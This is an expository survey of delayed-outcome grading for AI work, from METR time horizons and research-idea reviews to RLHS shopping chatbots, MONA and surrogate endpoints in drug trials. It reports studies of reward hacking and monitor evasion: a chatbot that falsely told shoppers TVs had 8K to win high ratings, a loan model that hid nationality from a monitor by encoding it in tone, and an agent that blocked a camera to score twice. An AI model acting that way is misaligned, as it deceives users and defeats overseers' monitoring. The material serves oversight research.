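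The measured fall from 46% to 35% could overstate or understate the true decline, depending on how accurate the verdicts were at each length. A researcher who receives six hours' worth of work might find more to object to than in three hours' worth, or might accept it because checking would take too long. Suppose the models' true success rate was 50% at both lengths. The measured rates would still be 46% and 35% if researchers accepted no faulty work but wrongly rejected 8% of the sound work on shorter requests and 30% on longer ones. If they instead rejected no sound work but accepted 10% of the faulty work on shorter requests and 20% on longer ones, the true decline would be steeper, from 40% to 19%.

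The two percentages aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the verdicts at each length, perhaps by having a second researcher examine the work closely or by checking a month later whether the first researcher had kept it. The estimated human times would need rechecking too, because moving a difficult request from one length band to another changes both rates.

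### Do benchmarks overstate real horizons?

The author Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results and popular forecasts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared internal measurements from OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for leading models. For 1 September 2026, Naam estimated an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. When Naam used estimates for the same models each company had measured, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

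The curve fitted above to OpenAI's two success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI looks plausible. The METR-style horizons he compares it with are less reliable. He derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is also far beyond what METR's earlier suite could measure, since METR considered even 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

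Naam also responds to critics, some of whom raised the problem of impossible tasks. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that doesn't exist, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't provide. Such requests lower 80% horizons far more than 50% horizons. Suppose the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 held exactly for possible requests, but 15% of requests at every length were impossible. Its 50% horizon would drop from 12 hours to 6.6, and its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to seven. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

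Grading errors can have the same effect. If every request were possible but the grader rejected 15% of sound work at every length, the measured horizons would shrink by just as much, even though the grader would be equally accurate on long and short work. A very short 80% horizon may therefore reflect a constant rate of false fails.

Impossible requests probably don't explain the whole gap. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, that is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's figures. In the example above, impossible requests reduced the 50% horizon by a factor of less than two.

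The kind of work probably matters more. A METR task states what counts as success, while a colleague's request may depend on last week's meeting or on preferences that nobody wrote down. An agent could therefore have a horizon of days on METR tasks and hours on a colleague's requests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found similar evidence at another workplace, the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models tested on the group's real tasks met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

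Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predict. Changes in what researchers delegate could hide some of the growth. Suppose that in June they delegated only well-specified four-hour requests, and the model completed 40% of them. By October it could complete 60% of such requests, but the researchers had become confident enough to make half of their requests vague, and it completed only 20% of those. The overall success rate would still be 40%. OpenAI could check for this by running its newer models on a fixed sample of the June requests.

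Most of these explanations don't imply that METR graded individual runs incorrectly. A benchmark can grade every run correctly and still be a poor guide to work it leaves out. But some overstatement does come from the grading itself. In METR's code review study, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

### Tasks chosen because they are easy to score

Naam attributes part of the gap to how people build benchmarks. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut work over messy work. METR's January revision is an example of this kind of selection. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and redefined another 40, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or agents could easily pass without doing the intended work.

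Repairs like these improve a benchmark. METR removed or redefined nearly a third of the suite, which shows that automatic scoring can need a lot of correction. But once METR has repaired or dropped the tasks that are hard to score, we can't infer from a low error rate on the tasks that remain how accurately people grade long work in general.

This matters most if long work is harder to score automatically. Suppose programs can score 80% of hour-long tasks and 20% of week-long tasks, and people grade the rest. Suppose also that programs are wrong 3% of the time and people 25% of the time, whatever the task's length. The overall error rate would still rise from about 7% for hour-long tasks to about 21% for week-long ones. A benchmark containing only tasks that programs can score would have a 3% error rate at both lengths.

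We don't know how much of this happens in practice, and longer tasks aren't always harder to score automatically. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, for example, has very long programming tasks that a machine can score.

Training adds to the effect of selection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers and developers can use reinforcement learning. It cautions that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. If developers train and evaluators test on easily scored tasks, the measured horizon will tend to grow faster than ability on other work.

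METR's judgment tasks include some of the work that automatic scoring excludes, but their scores are harder to check. METR's researchers had to score evaluation designs before anyone had built them and tried them on several models, and it may not be clear until then whether a design is useful.

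## Research ideas scored before and after they are carried out

Funders and supervisors judge most research ideas months or years before there are results, as METR's researchers did with the evaluation designs. Two linked studies from Stanford University tested such judgments. In the second, researchers carried out ideas that reviewers had scored in the first.

### Ideas judged on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each. The proposals covered seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving generated code. All concerned prompting (ways of instructing a language model), because such projects need few resources. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote competing proposals on the same topics. It produced 4,000 candidates per topic, of which only about 200 were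 distinct, and ranked them by comparing pairs.

A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. On a ten-point scale, the agent's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The agent's ideas scored a little higher on expected effectiveness and a little lower on feasibility, but those differences could be due to chance.

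The reviewers' grades were noisy. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half placed in the top and bottom quarters, the halves agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to a major conference, who could see results, agreed 72% of the time. The overall scores correlated closely with excitement and hardly at all with feasibility. The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best, since most writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

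### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. They chose their preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, some of whom had also reviewed proposals in the first study, wrote four or five reviews of each project, also without knowing the idea's source.

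| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell 1.0 to 1.8 points more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference is statistically significant. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects, this could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

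Neither group did especially well. On the effectiveness scale for finished projects, a 5 means mixed results and a 3 means no real improvement over existing methods.

Since the study compares each idea with itself, differences in quality between ideas can't explain the changes in score. The human ideas also serve as a control for anything that affects all finished projects, such as reviewers being stricter with papers than with proposals. Stricter reviewing may be why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall.

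The study's design can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of new evidence. The reviewers would probably have changed their minds just as much if the experiments had taken an afternoon instead of three months. The study measures the error that comes from grading ideas before the results exist, but not whether that error grows with a longer wait.

Some of the drop didn't depend on results. Reviewers of the finished projects complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. A careful reader could have spotted some of these problems in the proposals. But reviewers of the proposals rarely discussed experimental design, and some said their scores assumed the method would work.

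### Other explanations for the drop

Luck in the early ratings probably accounts for part of the fall in effectiveness scores. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas. Each score came from only two to four reviews and was partly luck, so the chosen AI ideas would probably have lost some of their advantage on a second scoring even if nobody had carried them out. If these gaps were entirely luck, the real fall was about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ideas, and the difference between the two falls would shrink from 1.8 points to about 1.1. Luck can't explain the drop in novelty scores in this way, because the chosen AI ideas were typical of the pool on that measure.

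The early scores for expected effectiveness were also only weakly correlated with the later scores for actual effectiveness, at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. With so few ideas, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 or more. Noise in the ratings could also hide a real connection. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

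The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, mostly to datasets, models and the wording of prompts. Si and colleagues checked that the core method stayed the same. In six of the AI ideas, automatic scoring replaced a planned evaluation by people. One of these proposals included ratings by native speakers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. A reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of manual evaluation. But leaving out all six ideas made the difference between AI and human ideas slightly larger. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, though reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the proposal.

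The later verdict, used here as the reference, is still an opinion, and opinions can change without new evidence. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers each to rate an idea from a recent paper in their field and to rate it again, typically about three weeks later. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be chance, so time alone is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly two points. Individual ratings were much less stable. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating would have to change by 4.4 points before the change was clearly more than noise. This is a good reason to trust the group averages in the Stanford study more than the scores of any single project.

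### Have newer models closed the gap?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can propose. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the full comparison with newer models, although some have covered half of it.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code and runs the experiments. They used it to test ideas from GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. When the task was to train a small model to do mathematics, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student's solution in a Stanford course. When the task was to train a small language model quickly, the best idea cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was about two minutes. Nobody had rated the ideas beforehand, so we can't tell whether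 reviewers would have picked the good ones.

The same system also provided rewards for training a model to propose ideas. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. So even when ideas are graded by their measured results, training on those grades may not lead to better discoveries.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments made before execution. Eleven reviewers compared 96 proposals by six mostly small models with 96 research papers from 2026. The proposals came closest to the papers on presentation, scoring 58 out of 100 against 63, and fell furthest behind on expected success, scoring 50 against 71. AI ideas had scored slightly higher than human ones on a similar question in the 2024 study, but these proposals faced a harder comparison, with ideas that people had already chosen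 to pursue and write up. The reviewers also correctly guessed that a proposal came from an AI 86% of the time, which may have influenced their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the reviewers' low expectations for them were not tested.

Research ideas can also be judged later by whether other researchers pursue similar ones. Zhong and colleagues gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 and checked how well their proposals covered the ideas in papers from 2026. The proposals' coverage was only 18% of the level that the human papers reached when compared with one another. *HindSight* (2026) applied a similar test to a language-model judge. The ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to have less in common with later research, with a rank correlation of −0.29.

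But resemblance to later papers is a questionable standard for judging ideas, because it counts a good idea that nobody else had as a failure. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest ratings from reviewers.

### Conference papers seven years later

Reviewers also struggle to predict the influence of finished papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence had run the selection process that year and assigned 166 of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, and each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

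Seven years later, they compared reviewers' scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Part of this difference arises because the conference accepted papers largely on their scores. Suppose that scores and later influence are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, and that the conference accepts the top quarter by score. Scores then vary about half as much among accepted papers as among all submissions, while everything else that affects influence varies as much as before. The correlation falls to about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones.

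The figure for rejected papers matches what Cortes and Lawrence found, but the figure for accepted papers is about two standard errors above the 0.05 they observed. Selection might also explain the remaining gap, because committees sometimes accept a low-scoring paper for some other strength, which weakens the correlation further. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

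Selection also affects the Stanford studies, because the agent put forward only its top-ranked ideas. The weak correlation between those ideas' scores before and after they were carried out therefore doesn't show that reviewers couldn't have told them from the hundreds the agent discarded.

Combining accepted and rejected papers would avoid the narrow range of scores, but the combined correlation looks strong partly because acceptance itself brings earlier publication and a larger audience. A high score can therefore lead to more citations even if the paper is no better.

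Citations are only a proxy for a paper's influence. They miss a method's use in industry or public policy, and they depend on how many people work on the topic. They may also depend on how clearly the paper is written. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, higher than their quality scores did, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers both make reviewers more confident and attract citations. Reviewers also weren't asked to predict influence when they scored quality. A rigorous paper that few people cite may have deserved its high score, so a low correlation with citations doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers made many grading errors.

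### Choosing experiments that finish within the test

Waiting seven years for reference verdicts is impractical for a benchmark, so *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments on problems where each result arrives quickly. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but doesn't write the code. A separate agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments. Human experts used the same agent, so differences in the results should mostly reflect research choices rather than programming skill.

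The eight tasks include selecting training data and adapting existing models. Each attempt may use 40 hours on a single graphics processor and last up to five days. The final score comes from test data withheld from the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best expert attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Most of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results with less computing.

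The benchmark also tests forecasting directly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. The models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy possible given random variation between runs. Reviewers of a new idea have a harder task because they have no earlier results to use.

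I think this is a better way to grade research choices than asking reviewers whether an idea sounds promising, but it works only for problems with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had never attempted the harder version.

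*TasteVal* also leaves out much of what the Stanford reviewers were trying to judge. It gives every participant the problem, so it can't show who would have chosen a good one. It also provides little evidence about who would produce a truly original idea, because neither the experts' submissions nor 540 of the models' final submissions contained an entirely new component.

It can still take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, whether a method works at a much larger scale, or whether other researchers can build on it. To find out how well early scores predict these outcomes, someone would have to carry out a random sample of ideas, including some that reviewers rated poorly, and follow the results for years.

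## Chatbot advice rated before and after the purchase

Shopping advice is a simpler case of a delayed outcome than research ideas. A conversation with a shopping chatbot takes a few minutes and the shopper reads all of it, so length can't explain an inaccurate rating. Only the outcome is delayed, until the shopper finds out whether the product does what they needed.

In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation and others on ratings given after a simulated result.

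### What shoppers expect and what they get

In a typical scenario, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three. Only the chatbot can read a table that lists each one's price and eight features, some marked "not specified". The shopper asks which televisions have 8K and what they cost, buys one or leaves, and rates the service from 1 to 5. Later the shopper learns whether the television has 8K.

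*True utility* measures how the decision turned out. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gives 0.77.

When rating the chatbot, the shopper can only guess the true utility. This guess is the *foresight value*, the utility the shopper expects given what they believe after the conversation. Suppose the chatbot recommends a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure that this is true. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, but the true utility is −1 if the television turns out not to have 8K.

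*Satisfaction* is the shopper's rating, which Liang and colleagues rescale to between −1 and 1. It depends on what the shopper expects, so a chatbot can raise it either by giving better advice or by making the shopper more optimistic. These shoppers misjudge what will happen next, whereas the raters that Lang and colleagues analysed couldn't see part of what had already happened.

### Training on ratings at the checkout

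During training, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper. It visited two stores, each with its own chatbot, and chose the store whose service it judged more satisfying. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these choices to train a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B, as a chatbot.

During training, satisfaction rose to 0.97 (about 4.9 out of 5) while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something that lacked the feature they had asked for. True utility would have been 0 if no one had bought anything. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K when none did.

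In the other version, the language model also simulated what happened after the purchase, such as whether the television met the requirement, before choosing between the stores. True utility ended at 0.18 and satisfaction at 0.41. With a second training algorithm, true utility was −0.51 for immediate ratings and again 0.18 for simulated outcomes. Chatbots that advised on restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

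An average of 0.18 is still low, although no advice could reach 1 in scenarios where none of the products is suitable.

### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop in one of ten scenarios, half with each type of chatbot. Both chatbots were built on Llama 3 8B. People who bought something learned whether the product met the requirement, then rated the service again and said whether they would return the product.

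| Chatbot trained on | Rating at purchase (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same ratings at purchase. Those ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but not detectably for the other. A satisfaction rating may therefore be a reasonable proxy for good advice only when the chatbot has not been trained to maximise it.

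The purchases were hypothetical and the replies were pre-written, and people spending their own money might check the chatbot's claims. The training also used a language model in place of human raters. Its choices matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but a model with a true agreement rate of 74% would still match all ten about 5% of the time.

Many users never give a rating, so a developer may have to infer success from how they react. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tested this with a small shopping agent and simulated users, some of whom politely gave up. Each night the agent learned from the attempts that its judge had classed as successes. Of five copies, two scored 55 and 57 after 14 days, close to the average of 62 for copies that learned from true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never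 recovered. Their training was ruined by a few mistakes the judge made on the first night, when each copy learned from one to three failed attempts in which the user had warmly thanked the agent and left.

### Why an imperfect simulator can help

A simulator can sometimes be wrong and still improve on the shopper's guess. The most important requirement is that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. A developer can meet it by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A false claim about 8K then raises the shopper's hopes without changing the simulated result.

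Suppose honest advice leads to a suitable purchase 90% of the time and flattering advice 20% of the time, and the simulator reports the wrong result at random in 20% of cases. Honest advice will then appear to succeed 74% of the time and flattering advice 32%. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 42, but honest advice still earns the higher reward. These random errors mostly slow learning, as in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Immediate ratings are more dangerous, because a chatbot can learn to raise them by flattering users.

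Liang and colleagues also tried using the chatbot's own small model as the simulator. True utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference that chance could explain. Using the same model may have worked because training on ratings seems to change a chatbot's claims more than its knowledge. *Machine Bullshit*, which reports on similar marketplace experiments, found that the trained model usually claimed that products had great features regardless of the facts it had, even though it hadn't become confused about those facts.

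Simulating only the customer's reaction doesn't help. In *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over a simulated audience in sales, elections and social media, and found that the models' messages became more deceptive or inflammatory.

### When the simulator is wrong in the same way

If the simulator wrongly represents every television from one brand as having 8K, it will reward a chatbot for each recommendation of that brand. A chatbot built on the same model is likely to make the same error, so it could give bad advice without lying, and the simulator would confirm it.

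The simulator may also lack the information it needs to produce the outcome that matters. A television's features fit in a small table, but to grade the database migration, a simulator would need information about how the billing system uses the renewal dates and what happens when day and month are swapped. Without it, the simulator would probably produce three months of correct invoices and make the employee more confident in a mistaken pass. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture a process with many stages over a long period.

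Further training can make an accurate simulator less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted the probability of hazardous outcomes to within 2.4 percentage points. Training it on a truthful judge's pairwise choices, using the standard Bradley-Terry formula, moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that none of the listed possibilities could produce. Training it on outcomes instead of choices moved at most 1.4 points.

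Even a correct simulation can leave out a better alternative. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes named only the more expensive one. The shopper bought it and got adjustable racks. The simulated results covered only the product the shopper bought, so they didn't show that a model with adjustable racks was available for $180 less.

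The more later results count, the further ahead the rater must see. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater accurately sees the next *N* steps, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the comparison between two ways of behaving can be wrong by at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. For a rater who sees 50 steps, this limit is 0.5% when γ is 0.9 and 60% when γ is 0.99.

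Seeing only a little further ahead can make a judgment worse. In the household task studied by Liu and colleagues, the agent put the mug in the cabinet before heating it, then had to take it out again. When the judge saw only the immediate result of each action, it raised its score for putting the mug away too early to 0.90.

### Rewarding what an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose almost the opposite remedy in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step by where it seems likely to lead, and training does not use what actually follows.

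Let *r*ᵢ be the immediate reward for step *i*. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

*r*ᵢ + E[γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …],

where E is the average over what might happen next. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval of the current step, *A*ᵢ, and maximises

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

Suppose a step lowers the measured reward by 1 now and raises it by 5 later. If we ignore the discount γ, ordinary training credits the step with +4, whether it really improves the work or just fools the grader. Under MONA, the agent learns to take the step only if the overseer thinks its future benefit is worth more than 1.

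In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model processed simulated loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

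With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the debt-to-income ratio as very low for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, but warned that the expenses of an otherwise identical English teacher left very little disposable income. The model's score fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues switched nationalities in the applications, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

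The MONA version received the same rewards, but training did not credit the rewriting step for the success of the later decision. The model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and switching nationalities made little difference.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing approval on outcomes. They let a fixed copy of a model finish each application and rewarded the rewrite according to the resulting decision. The hidden signals came back, which is a serious objection to grading with simulated outcomes. A simulation can accurately show a high score without showing that the agent cheated to get it.

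However, MONA alone wouldn't have fixed the shopping chatbot. The false claim about 8K takes only one reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent faults that fit within a single step. If the overseer is a shopper who believes the claim, the approval is no better than the immediate rating. An overseer with the product table could reject the claim at once. This makes the shopping case an easy example of a delayed outcome, because whether the television had 8K was already settled before the conversation began.

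### The cost of limited foresight

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behaviour if the overseer's approval exactly matches the future value of each step under the best possible behaviour. If the approval matches the future value under an expert's behaviour, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Real overseers will miss some good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained on those players' approval probably wouldn't have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback was too great for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor in other ways.

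*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but it can block a camera and score twice. In the original experiment's published data, the agent used this trick in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs and never used the trick.

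Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers that had learned from examples. The best version also avoided the trick, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. This doesn't show that learned approval has to reduce performance so much, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at most things also has little opportunity to cheat, which may be why this one avoided the trick.

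A compromise is to train the agent on real rewards for a few steps ahead. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in this grid, the agent needed a longer training horizon to complete the task. When the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera again.

### What the grader has to know

The employee who graded the database migration would have a very different job under each remedy. With simulated outcomes, they would look at a simulated quarter of invoices and decide whether it was acceptable. Almost anyone at the company could do that, and most of the difficulty would be in building a simulator that included the billing system.

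With MONA, an engineer would have to judge the agent's decision to switch off the date rule when the agent made it. The engineer would need to recognise that disabling a check on incoming data is risky, but wouldn't need to foresee the wrong charges. However, the migration had about 4,000 actions, and someone, or a model trained on their judgments, would have to evaluate them all. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately. On long tasks, this brings back the problem of limited reviewing time.

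Simulation therefore depends mainly on how well someone can model the delay, and MONA on how well someone can review the steps. A company could also use early measurements that have predicted later outcomes, as drug researchers do.

### Longer tasks in 2026

Chatbot developers still mostly train their models on ratings from single sessions and rarely measure longer-term outcomes, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and users' well-being. Some researchers have started to train agents on later results in games and simulated businesses, where the researchers can restart the simulation from a saved point.

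*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) uses hindsight to train a judge for Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Current scores often disagreed with eventual outcomes, and off-the-shelf judges had trouble recognising these cases. The researchers replayed games from saved positions, trained a judge on how they turned out, and used its scores as rewards. The new judge was better at identifying positions that would turn out well, and its rewards helped most in the middle of the game. Over full games, combining them with simpler signals worked better. This supports the case for hindsight on long tasks, but the researchers could use the game itself as an exact simulator.

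*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that run a simulated business, which, unlike a real company, can be rerun from an earlier point. The paper restores the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and lets the agent continue in four different ways. All four continuations share the same history and the same future luck, so differences in their results come from the agent's decisions.

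When real outcomes arrive quickly, an agent can use them without a simulator. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed weeks of real news, market data and social media to agents. In two of the eight tasks, the agents could see within hours how their alerts or recommendations had turned out. One method ran three copies of an agent and each day accepted the work of the copy that had done best so far. This helped when a single agent would have persisted with a poor initial strategy. The learning happened during the work, without changing the model's weights.

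*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also trains agents on long tasks, but there "hindsight" means judging a run's earlier steps by its final result. That result is available as soon as the run ends, so the method doesn't address delayed outcomes.

No 2026 study appears to have tested MONA on long tasks with language-model agents. Heath's runs on the small grid last at most 50 steps.

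## Drug trials and job training: grading before the outcome arrives

Medical researchers and economists often have to judge a treatment or programme years before the outcomes that matter are known. They use early measurements, which they call *surrogates*, as proxies for those outcomes. In some cases they also waited for the late outcomes, so we can see how well the surrogates worked.

### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

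Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers are more likely than other survivors to die of heart problems. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented sudden deaths.

The investigators first gave each patient a drug and used a portable recorder to check whether it suppressed the beats. It did for about three-quarters of the patients who had started by March 1989. Only these patients, who had all improved on the proxy, went on to the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

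Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate over an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart-related deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that the investigators had stopped both drugs early because of the deaths. The largest increase was in deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, and the investigators could not explain it. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning.

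### The surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the proxy and better proxy values are associated with better outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients don't. The drug suppresses extra heartbeats in most patients, but a separate effect raises the risk of death by five percentage points for everyone who takes it.

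| | Patients with frequent extra beats | Patients with few | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500, of whom 10% die | 500, of whom 4% die | 70 |
| Drug | 100, of whom 15% die | 900, of whom 9% die | 96 |

The drug cuts the number of patients with frequent extra beats from 500 to 100, and in both groups those patients are more likely to die than the rest. Someone who knew only the death rates without the drug would predict 46 deaths with it (10% of 100 plus 4% of 900), but 96 patients die.

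Here the drug causes harm by a route that bypasses the proxy, which is one of three dangers that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. Another danger is that the proxy and the outcome may share a cause. If a scarred heart causes both extra beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats leaves the scar in place, and the drug has no benefit to offset its side effects.

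The remaining danger is that the treatment may change the proxy in people other than those for whom it matters. Suppose that extra beats are harmless in 90 patients out of 100 and fatal in the other ten. A drug that removes them in 60 of the 90 and provokes them in five of the ten leaves 55 fewer patients with extra beats but causes five deaths. Extra beats do cause deaths in this example, so even proof that the proxy causes the outcome isn't enough. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes this point in general terms.

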